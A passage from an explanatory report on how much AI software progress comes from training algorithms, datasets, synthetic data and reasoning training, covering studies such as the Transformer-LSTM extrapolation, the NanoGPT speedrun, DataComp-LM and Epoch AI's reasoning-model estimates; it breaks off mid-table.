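Nobody improved the software in these three years. Researchers would correctly measure how much compute the older method needs with either baseline, but they would report rapid exponential progress with LSTMs and none with ordinary Transformers.

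This matters for estimates based on past models. Ho and colleagues modeled software progress as a function of publication date, but training compute for notable models was also growing by about 4x a year. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, an estimate based only on date may count the effect of more compute as the effect of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, not time, may explain most of the measured progress.

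The software gain is real. The Transformer saved large amounts of compute in 2023, and giving an LSTM a bigger budget could not have saved as much. But the gain's growth rate over the years doesn't measure how quickly researchers were finding new improvements.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer run in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The 2023 estimate therefore extends the Transformer line by about five orders of magnitude. It extends the LSTM line by about eight, since an LSTM would need around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the Transformer. A slight bend in the lines would greatly change the estimate.

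Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they anchored the line to the measured error at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without that anchor, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. The anchored range is more reasonable because removing the anchor also changes the predicted errors at the sizes they trained. But it is still wide enough to include 22,000x, so the rough agreement with Ho and colleagues is weak support for either estimate. The conclusion that the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing contributed most of the gain held under all these changes.

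The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, but a bigger concern is that the LSTMs may not have been tuned as well as the Transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. LSTM recipes from before the Transformer used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Removing it lowered one small LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM line, a reduction that large would otherwise take about eight times the compute. If better settings would help large LSTMs more than small ones, the Transformer's advantage at scale is smaller than estimated.

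Calling the other changes scale-invariant is also an approximation. The Retro exponent is 0.089 and the modern exponent is 0.093. If these values are exact, the gain from the newer components would roughly double between 10^15 FLOP and the 2023 budget.

An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several studies of other tasks found that the choice of architecture or optimiser hardly changed the slope. The Transformer exponent of 0.093 is close to what another group measured with the same tokenizer and slightly different text. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text, so the slope depends on more than the architecture.

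Cunningham and colleagues write that the study shows "conclusively" that past progress has been largely biased towards large scales. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They also suggest that labs may have looked for methods that work well in large runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If so, the bias may partly come from what researchers chose to look for, and they might find more gains at a fixed scale if their compute stopped growing.

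The study covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning training and most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. It also includes no experiments on datasets.

### Evidence from slightly larger models

Earlier work had suggested that Transformers might depend on scale in this way. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every size, and "compute-dependent" ones, which show most of their benefit in large runs. They tested several of each on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training every version for 50,000 steps. They measured the gain from each improvement as the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final error, divided by the number the altered model needed to reach the same error. If the altered model never reached that error, they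 used its own best error as the target instead.

| Change | Expected type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LayerNorm | Compute-independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | Compute-independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
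| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

A value below 1 means the change wasted training compute. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when running the finished model, and sparse attention reduces the compute needed to process long texts by letting each word refer to only some of the earlier ones. Both wasted less training compute in the larger model, but neither had a measured gain above 1. They could still help at larger scales, but these results don't show that they do.

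The figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile. Sparse attention ended with a lower error than the plain model (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition. If the errors are right, sparse attention did help at this size, and the case for compute dependence is stronger than the reported gains suggest.

The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from about 3.5x to 1.8x when the model's parameter count roughly doubled. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but quoting only the 3.5x would overstate the benefit. Multiplying the individual gains predicts 3.65x and 1.92x, close to the measured results. Gundlach and colleagues found that combined gains fell well short of such a prediction, so the amount of overlap seems to depend on which changes are combined.

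For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues used published translation results from 2017. One Transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of at least 23x. On English-to-French, a larger Transformer matched a combination of earlier models with about 52 times less compute. From these results, they estimate a gain of 20x to 50x. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 77x at 2017 compute levels is higher but of the same order, even though the task was different and the earlier systems were not all LSTMs. The comparison is a useful check on the first part of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, but it provides little evidence about their 352x estimate at 2023 budgets.

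Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to find, because an important method may look useless in a small experiment. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a less technical account by one of the team, estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the past cumulative gain. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of top-end chips, far more than independent researchers have. Both could be right, since Gundlach and colleagues' experiments revealed the Transformer's steeper slope in very small models, but only because they trained a range of sizes and knew what to look for.

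### Public speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible. Contestants modify the training code for a model like the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and must reach the same error on the same collection of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the hardware and the target stay fixed, the fall in the record time is a fairly direct measure of software progress at that size.

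METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Most of the speedup came early. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July. From January 2025 to March 2026 it fell by a little over half, a speedup of about 1.9x a year.

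The early gains came mainly from catching up with existing research. The first changes included tripling the learning rate, changing its schedule and adding rotary encoding, according to a copy of the project's early notes on Ecosyste.ms. A METR researcher classified all 77 records by where their ideas came from, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6x. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

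METR attributes most of the speedup, about 21x of the 31x, to shallow and moderate changes rather than deep ideas. One such change was adopting a newly released library that made training 30% faster. Contributors set the early records mostly by changing the network design. They later turned to attention and to dividing work between chips, and more recently to optimisers and low-level code. Four records are credited to an AI system alongside a person.

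The official records include only successes, so they don't show how many failed attempts each one took.

Hans Gundlach analysed the same contest in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). He used AI models to estimate how many FLOP each record-setting run needed, and found that almost all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Faster execution of the same operations contributed only about 1.1x, possibly because the starting code, written in 2024, already ran efficiently.

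Some of the gains carry over to larger models. One early record introduced Muon, a new optimiser, which METR notes was later used to train two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Their developers found it useful, but that doesn't show it saved as much compute as in the speedrun. In a separate contest with a 350-million-parameter model, contributors achieved most of the improvement in one step by reusing methods from the small model. Gundlach found similar gains in training curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though they were slightly smaller than at the small size.

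These models are still tiny by current standards. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, says some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. A learning-rate adjustment might help only at one model size, for example, and contestants who try hundreds of variations against one target will find many such adjustments. Gundlach suspects this is one reason the speedrun implies a 6.8x gain for 2019 to 2023, while the experiments in his earlier paper predict 2.85x. He also thinks that paper probably missed some innovations.

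### What the 700x figure measures

Combining the speedrun with the earlier history of GPT-2 gives larger totals. Cunningham and colleagues say software progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They give no source, but the figure is close to the 707x estimated by Parker Whitfill, a co-author. According to METR, Whitfill's comparison holds hardware fixed, so newer chips do not explain the fall.

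Whitfill's figure, however, includes faster execution from methods such as FlashAttention and less precise number formats. METR reports that Whitfill and Gundlach both find FLOP savings of about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Over seven years that comes to between 27x and 41x, so faster execution accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency in terms of training compute but illustrate it with training time, and the two measures give very different totals here.

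Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whose code the speedrun started from, compared the cost of training the full-sized GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He puts the original run at 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, or about $43,000. His code beat the original's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. That is a 600x reduction, or 2.5x a year, but newer chips account for part of it. Gundlach estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell about 10x to 11x between 2019 and 2024. Taking that out leaves roughly 55x to 60x for software, or about 1.8x a year.

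METR also cites a figure of about 75x from Gundlach, which may not measure the same thing as the 707x. The 75x matches the fall in cost from about $50,000 in 2019 to the $672 that Karpathy paid to reproduce the model in 2024. If it comes from that comparison, it ends two years earlier than the 707x and includes savings from cheaper hardware.

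## Experiments on training data, and data made by models

The experiments on training algorithms changed the network and kept the text the same. Experiments that change the text and keep the network the same are harder to score. A model is usually best at predicting the kind of text it trained on, so its error depends on which text the researcher picks for the test. Gundlach and colleagues mention this difficulty when noting that their study has no dataset experiments. Researchers mostly compare datasets by testing the trained models on benchmark questions, but a model can also score well because its training text happens to resemble the questions.

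### From web pages to training text

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments on which ways of cleaning this archive produce better models. For each model size, the training recipe stayed fixed and only the text changed. The main measure, the core score, averages 22 tasks and runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

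The first step is to extract the readable text from each page. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but it is full of menus and other boilerplate. When Li and colleagues extracted the text again with better tools, the core score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 20.7 to about 24. Several well-known older datasets use the ready-made version, which may partly explain why they produce weaker models.

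Developers then remove duplicates, but this can make the data worse. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, began by removing every page that also appeared in a more recent snapshot of the web. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and barely improved the model. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online and appear again in later snapshots, so this method removes them from older snapshots and leaves the worse pages. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better.

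Quality filtering comes next. Li and colleagues tried several filters on text that simple rules had already cleaned, again with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| How the filter chooses pages | Core score |
| --- | --- |
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by links from other pages | 26.1 |
| A language model judges whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| A small language model finds the page easy to predict | 29.0 |
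| A simple classifier looks at words and word pairs | 30.2 |

The simplest classifier worked best, but its training examples mattered a lot. It learns to tell good pages from ordinary ones by studying examples of each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the pages it selected scored 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they came from popular Reddit explanations and a collection of instructions and answers. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing text.

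The last step is mixing in other sources. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and questions from Stack Exchange. This raised the core score by 2.2 points for C4, an older web dataset, but lowered it by 1.2 points for their own filtered dataset. Filtering had presumably already provided the benefit that the other sources gave C4.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the finished dataset scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. The comparison favors the dataset because Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the efficient amount for its size, and the last few trillion probably added little. The result also depends on the test. A model from a smaller run used about seven times less compute than Llama 2 7B and beat it by 5 points on MMLU, but roughly tied on the core score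 (48.9 against 49.2) and lost on the full set of 53 tasks (31.8 against 34.1). The gain from the better data and whatever else differed between the two models is therefore more than 7x on MMLU, about 7x on the core score, and less than 7x on the full set.

### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to measure data and algorithms on the same scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite this work as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect. Patel and Han picked one published model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

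They trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset, with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and training text. Every model used the same tokenizer and maximum text length, so the experiments don't measure improvements to either. The score was an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

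The gain is the older version's compute budget divided by the smallest budget with which the newer version matched its score. When the older version's budget was 10^19 FLOP, better model recipes gave a gain of 3.7x and better data gave 12.0x, so the newer data needed only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the same score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
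| --- | --- | --- |
| Model recipe | 1.24x (1.19x to 1.29x) | 3.7x |
| Data | 1.51x (1.45x to 1.57x) | 12.0x |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | 44x |
| Both changes, measured together | 1.57x (1.49x to 1.65x) | 15x |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with Patel and Han's claim that the two gains are mostly independent. Independent gains should multiply to about 44x, but the joint estimate of 1.57x a year compounds to only 15x over six years. Even the low ends of the separate estimates' error bars multiply to 26x, which is above the joint estimate's high end of 20x.

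Their claim comes from a different calculation. They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset. This explained 88% of the variation, and the other 12% is some mixture of noise and interaction. A good fit across 49 combinations can still miss badly on the newest recipe with the newest data, which is the combination that matters most here. Even if the effects on the score add up, the compute savings multiply only if a tenfold increase in compute always adds the same number of points. That is unlikely for small models on multiple-choice tests, where many scores are close to what guessing would give.

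The shortfall could mean that the gains overlap, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined changes to the network. It could also arise because better data cuts the budget to 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and the newer recipe may help less in a smaller run. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In either case, how the 15x divides between data and the recipe depends on which is counted first. If data is first, it contributes 12x and the recipe adds only 1.25x. If the recipe is first, it contributes 3.7x and data adds about 4x. Data's share is therefore between 52% and 92% on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the two orders, as in a Shapley decomposition, gives about 7x for data and 2.2x for the recipe. Data still contributes more, but the evidence for a large lead is weaker than 12.0x against 3.7x suggests.

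Some individual results are also odd. The Pile, a 2020 dataset with 22 sources including patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because its variety doesn't help with ordinary English quiz questions. The NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, which they suspect is noise. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and expect the true uncertainty for model recipes to be larger than their error bars.

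A joint gain of 1.57x a year is far below the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from past models. Patel and Han point out that their runs are too small to show many of the improvements that depend on scale. They also left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, so their 12.0x covers little more than better collection and selection of web text.

### Steady progress or one jump

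Gundlach and colleagues read the DataComp-LM results as showing that most older web datasets are within about 3x of each other in training efficiency, for runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The much larger 12.0x figure covers different datasets. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li and colleagues claim roughly 10x for their own filtered dataset, and Patel and Han's series also ends with a classifier-filtered dataset.

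The average of 1.51x a year may reflect a single large jump around 2024. When 7-billion-parameter models were trained on about 140 billion tokens, four older datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9, and the finished DataComp-LM dataset scored 44.1. After years of rule-based cleaning, the older datasets differed by less than 3 points. The new pipeline, with its classifier, then added about 7. If there was one large jump, the average is a poor guide to how fast data will improve from here, since developers can only switch from rules to classifiers once.

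### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho says AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best argument that most software progress comes from data. Millidge thinks forecasters should model AI progress with three terms (compute, algorithms and data), because "algorithmic progress" has become a name for whatever compute doesn't explain.

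His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to data that is much closer to the tasks people test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. He compares this to coaching a student for an exam. Llama 2 may well know more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. He also points to the revenue of Surge AI and Scale AI, which sell human-written training data. Each made around $1 billion a year, much of it apparently from AI labs.

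Millidge admits that he relies more on experience than on detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3 also trained on much more text and so used more compute. Labs' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves them. As a proper test, Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute, and he expected the datasets to matter most. Patel and Han ran roughly this experiment about a year later, and their small-scale results matched his expectation.

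The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes a separate case. Google DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, using about a tenth of the compute. Nobody had used distillation or synthetic data, and no algorithm in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Better-filtered web text is a plausible explanation, but this is one benchmark, and the comparison doesn't show that data was the cause.

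There is a strong reply to Millidge if "algorithmic progress" means the 22,000x from the 2024 study. Ho and colleagues derived that figure from how well models predict text from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, and better data may hardly affect those scores. An experiment in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2026) happens to show this quite directly. It compared two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text. One model's text was all natural web pages, while 32% of the other's was pages that a language model had rewritten.

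| Test text | Error with natural text | Error with 32% rewritten | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.682 | 0.673 | −1.3% |
| Penn Treebank | 0.851 | 0.843 | −0.9% |
| RedPajama (a broad mixture) | 0.946 | 0.775 | −18% |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | −37% |

The change in data made a huge difference for code but almost none on the two sources that the 2024 estimate relies on. Even a 1% lower error can match the gain from some extra compute, but if much of the progress in data has been of this kind, it would mostly be missing from the 22,000x.

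Prediction error can even rise while benchmark scores improve. Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb, a general web dataset, with FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier selected for educational content. Models trained on the subset did better on exam-style benchmarks but were worse at predicting most kinds of ordinary web text. They did predict Wikipedia better, so an estimate based on Wikipedia text should capture some of this gain.

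Millidge and Gundlach et al. may therefore both be right. Changes to the network and a better balance between model size and amount of text could account for most of the fall in prediction error up to 2023, and data could account for much of the improvement on benchmarks since then. Ho finds data the more plausible explanation for the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. But he isn't convinced that data explains enough of the progress, because researchers in some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

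### Why small models may exaggerate the value of filtering

Patel and Han give a reason to doubt that their 12.0x would hold at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so training them on useless text takes up room that better text could have used. A large model has capacity to spare and may learn from mediocre text without losing much.

Large training runs also need more text than a strict filter leaves. DataComp-LM's finished dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original 240 trillion. A developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, would have to go through that dataset about four times, or through the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu more than eleven times. The model learns less with each repetition, so at some point a larger dataset of lower average quality becomes the better choice.

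Li and colleagues checked whether small experiments predict larger ones. They scored ten datasets using models with 412 million parameters and again using models with 6.9 billion, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84. The correlation between scores from models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters was 0.98. This suggests that results from small models carry over to larger ones, but the experiments didn't test what happens when text is scarce. At every size, the pool had about 57 times as many tokens as the model needed, so even a filter that discarded 90% left more than enough.

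Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that the best training dataset depended on the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute budget. They made 23 versions of Common Crawl text with different filters and rewrites, and trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The data changed both the level and the slope of the scaling curves, so a dataset that does better in small runs can do worse in large ones. They warn that small tests often mislead, and recommend comparing whole curves. Some of their disagreement with Li and colleagues may be due to measuring prediction error instead of benchmark performance.

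A large modern run, though, would exhaust OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens almost immediately. Newer datasets are much larger, so their advantage over OpenWebText would be bigger at the frontier, even if their filtering mattered less.

### Pages that models label

AI models have helped improve training data in two main ways, by judging text and by writing it. FineWeb-Edu is a well-documented example of judging. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used most of these ratings to train a much smaller classifier, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

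They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The filtered text raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. FineWeb-Edu reached about the same MMLU score with 38 billion tokens as Matrix, another public dataset, did with 300 billion. The models were the same size, so FineWeb-Edu needed roughly one-eighth of the compute to reach that score. This is weaker evidence about general ability, because the filter selects the kind of text that exam questions come from. Sorting the pages took 6,000 H100 GPU hours.

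The language model rated the pages, but people made the decisions that turned the ratings into a better dataset. Penedo and colleagues tried several wordings of the request. They told the model to concentrate on primary and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages. They also tested different cut-off scores before choosing 3. People could have done the rating themselves. At a minute a page, 460,000 pages would take one person working full-time about four years, or a team of fifty about a month. AI made this filter cheaper and probably allowed it to be built sooner, but the idea didn't depend on AI.

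A language model is not always the best judge, either. In the DataComp-LM tests, asking one whether each page was helpful gave a score of 28.6, compared with 30.2 for the simple word classifier. But the classifier had some indirect help from AI, because one of its two sources of good examples was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers.

### Text that models write

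Rewriting is harder to imagine without AI. The largest run by Roberts and colleagues used a 22-billion-parameter model and about 75 billion tokens of text. Of those tokens, 24 billion were rewrites, which is more text than any team of people could produce for an experiment.

The rewriter was SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had turned each page into a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers, or an explanation in mathematical style. To find the best share of rewritten text, Roberts and colleagues extended the usual scaling law with a term that depends on this share. They also charged the cost of rewriting to the compute budget:

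total compute = 6ND + 4·M·R·D

Here N is the number of parameters in the new model, D is its training text in tokens, M is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of text that is rewritten. The 4 comes from two operations per parameter to read each token of the original and two more to write each token of the new version. With R at 32%, rewriting adds about 73% to the training compute of a 500-million-parameter model but under 2% to that of a 22-billion-parameter model. This is one reason the best share grows with scale. For general web text, it rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. Four runs at the larger budget tested the predicted share of 32%, which did better than 0%, 50% or 100%.

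The 32% run is limited evidence that a model can surpass another model whose output it was trained on. It predicted text better than SmolLM2 did on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute, though SmolLM2 was slightly ahead on average over all 16. The run with no rewritten text also beat SmolLM2 on six of the ten sources where the 32% run won. The comparison uses the version of SmolLM2 that its developers had tuned to follow instructions, which often makes a model worse at predicting raw web pages.

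For mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text rose to 100%. SmolLM2's developers had trained it on specialised mathematics and code, while the natural web text in the experiment contained much less of either. The rewrites passed on some of what SmolLM2 had learned from that specialised data. This makes them a kind of distillation, with the same accounting problem as DistilBERT, whose saving disappears once the teacher's training is counted. The formula leaves out the compute used to train SmolLM2, which was around eleven times as much as the largest new model took.

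Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on textbook-style lessons and exercises that stronger models wrote. In the DataComp-LM comparison of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Phi-3 had the highest core score (61.0, against 57.6 for Llama 3 8B) and came second to Alibaba's Qwen-2 on MMLU. Li and colleagues had no figure for how much text Phi-3 trained on, so we can't convert these results into a compute-equivalent gain. Exercise-style text may also help more on exams than on other tasks, which is Millidge's point about coaching.

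A frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from. To imitate this situation, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, this beat the best result from natural text alone, even though the rewriter had been trained only on that same text. The benefit presumably comes from training on the same content in different words, since the 3-billion-parameter model started to get worse after three passes through the natural text.

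This is a small, working example of a model improving its successor. How much rewriting adds depends on how well repeating the original data works. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that models overfit when they repeat a limited dataset with standard settings. The best value for weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, was 30 times the usual one. Rewriting's advantage over repetition could shrink if the baseline were corrected in this way. Roberts and colleagues' result also covers only one round of rewriting, so it doesn't show that a second or third would help further.

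In the 2026 experiments, synthetic text worked best when mixed with natural text. Ardalani and colleagues tested three styles of rewriting, with rewritten text making up 33%, 67% or 100% of the data. Mixtures consistently did better than natural or synthetic text alone, and the best ratio changed as models grew. In the scaling law of Roberts and colleagues, the best synthetic share levels off as compute grows, at about a third for general web text and about 77% for question answering. If these curves hold at the frontier, rewriting can stretch a limited supply of human text but can't replace it.

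In all of these projects, AI did work that improved the training data, and people couldn't have done the rewriting at that scale. That meets the definition of AI-driven software progress. But researchers devised the improvements. They chose the rewriting styles and filters, trained models to compare them, and decided what to keep. Patel and Han relay a suggestion that this kind of trial and error would suit automated researchers, because a system can test a new filter by training a small model on the filtered data. The language model in *Data Darwinism Part II* does a little more than rate or rewrite data, since it finds the defects itself, although people still told it to look for them.

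## Reinforcement learning and reasoning training

The experiments on training algorithms and datasets all stopped at the end of pre-training. Much of the work on recent models comes afterwards, when developers train them to solve problems by trial and error. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known "reasoning model", a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

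### How trial and error produces long reasoning

Developers start with problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that has to pass tests. One training step then goes roughly like this, using the batch sizes in Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*:

1. The model receives 48 problems and writes 16 separate attempts at each. Every attempt is a stretch of reasoning followed by a final answer.
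2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the training code subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The code adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely.
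5. The updated model writes the next batch of attempts.

If all 16 attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The program in step 2 checks only the final answer, so this loop doesn't specify how the model should reason. The usual explanation for the long reasoning is that the model is right more often when it checks its work or tries a second method, both of which take more words. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off the reasoning at about 12,000 tokens to keep it from growing out of control. Developers can also fine-tune the model on worked examples of reasoning, as OpenAI did for o1.

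It isn't clear how much of this is new ability. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared its solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the model's 16 earlier solutions, though the original model might occasionally have used that strategy in a larger sample.

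On most mathematics tests, the trained model solved more problems than the original with one try but fewer with 1,024. On BoxNet, a task where the original model rarely succeeded, training raised the share of problems solved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports gains at every number of tries on tasks that take many rounds of interaction. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make a model use its existing abilities more reliably and, on some tasks, to extend what it can do.

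### The 10x estimate

Anson Ho and Arden Berg expressed the gain from reasoning training as an equivalent increase in training compute in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They plotted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1's score, then divided that amount by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

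The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and on the order of 10x on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a gain of between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so the extra compute explains little of the gain.

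The pairing of models is partly guesswork. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than reasoning training, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Part of the curve's rise with compute also comes from better pre-training software, which makes the gain from reasoning look smaller.

The gain doesn't extend to every task. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing. Reasoning models were barely better at a creative writing benchmark or at GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. But this training works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and most benchmarks are made of such tasks, so the share of ordinary work that doesn't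 benefit is probably higher than 10%. In the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, training on mathematics also made models worse at some other subjects, and it often helped Qwen where it hurt Google's Gemma.

The gain also requires more compute at run time. Even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5. Turning it on multiplied that number by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens as 3.5. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model with ten times as much pre-training compute would have had about 3.2 times as many parameters and used about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The reasoning model therefore uses at least six times as much compute per question as that larger model would.

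Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers. Ho and Berg estimate that the two contributed about equally, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking already showed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The philosopher Toby Ord gives training a much smaller share. On MATH level 5, he finds that training added 6 percentage points with the number of tokens held fixed, and that reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. But Ord notes that the model had to learn to use that many tokens, so the 28 points also depend on training. The split depends mostly on how one assigns credit for gains that require both training and longer answers.

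### Methods that change the curve

Ho and Berg had to work with finished models. Khatri and colleagues ran controlled experiments instead, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve as reinforcement-learning compute C increased:

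R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling, the score with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

| Change | Effect on the curve |
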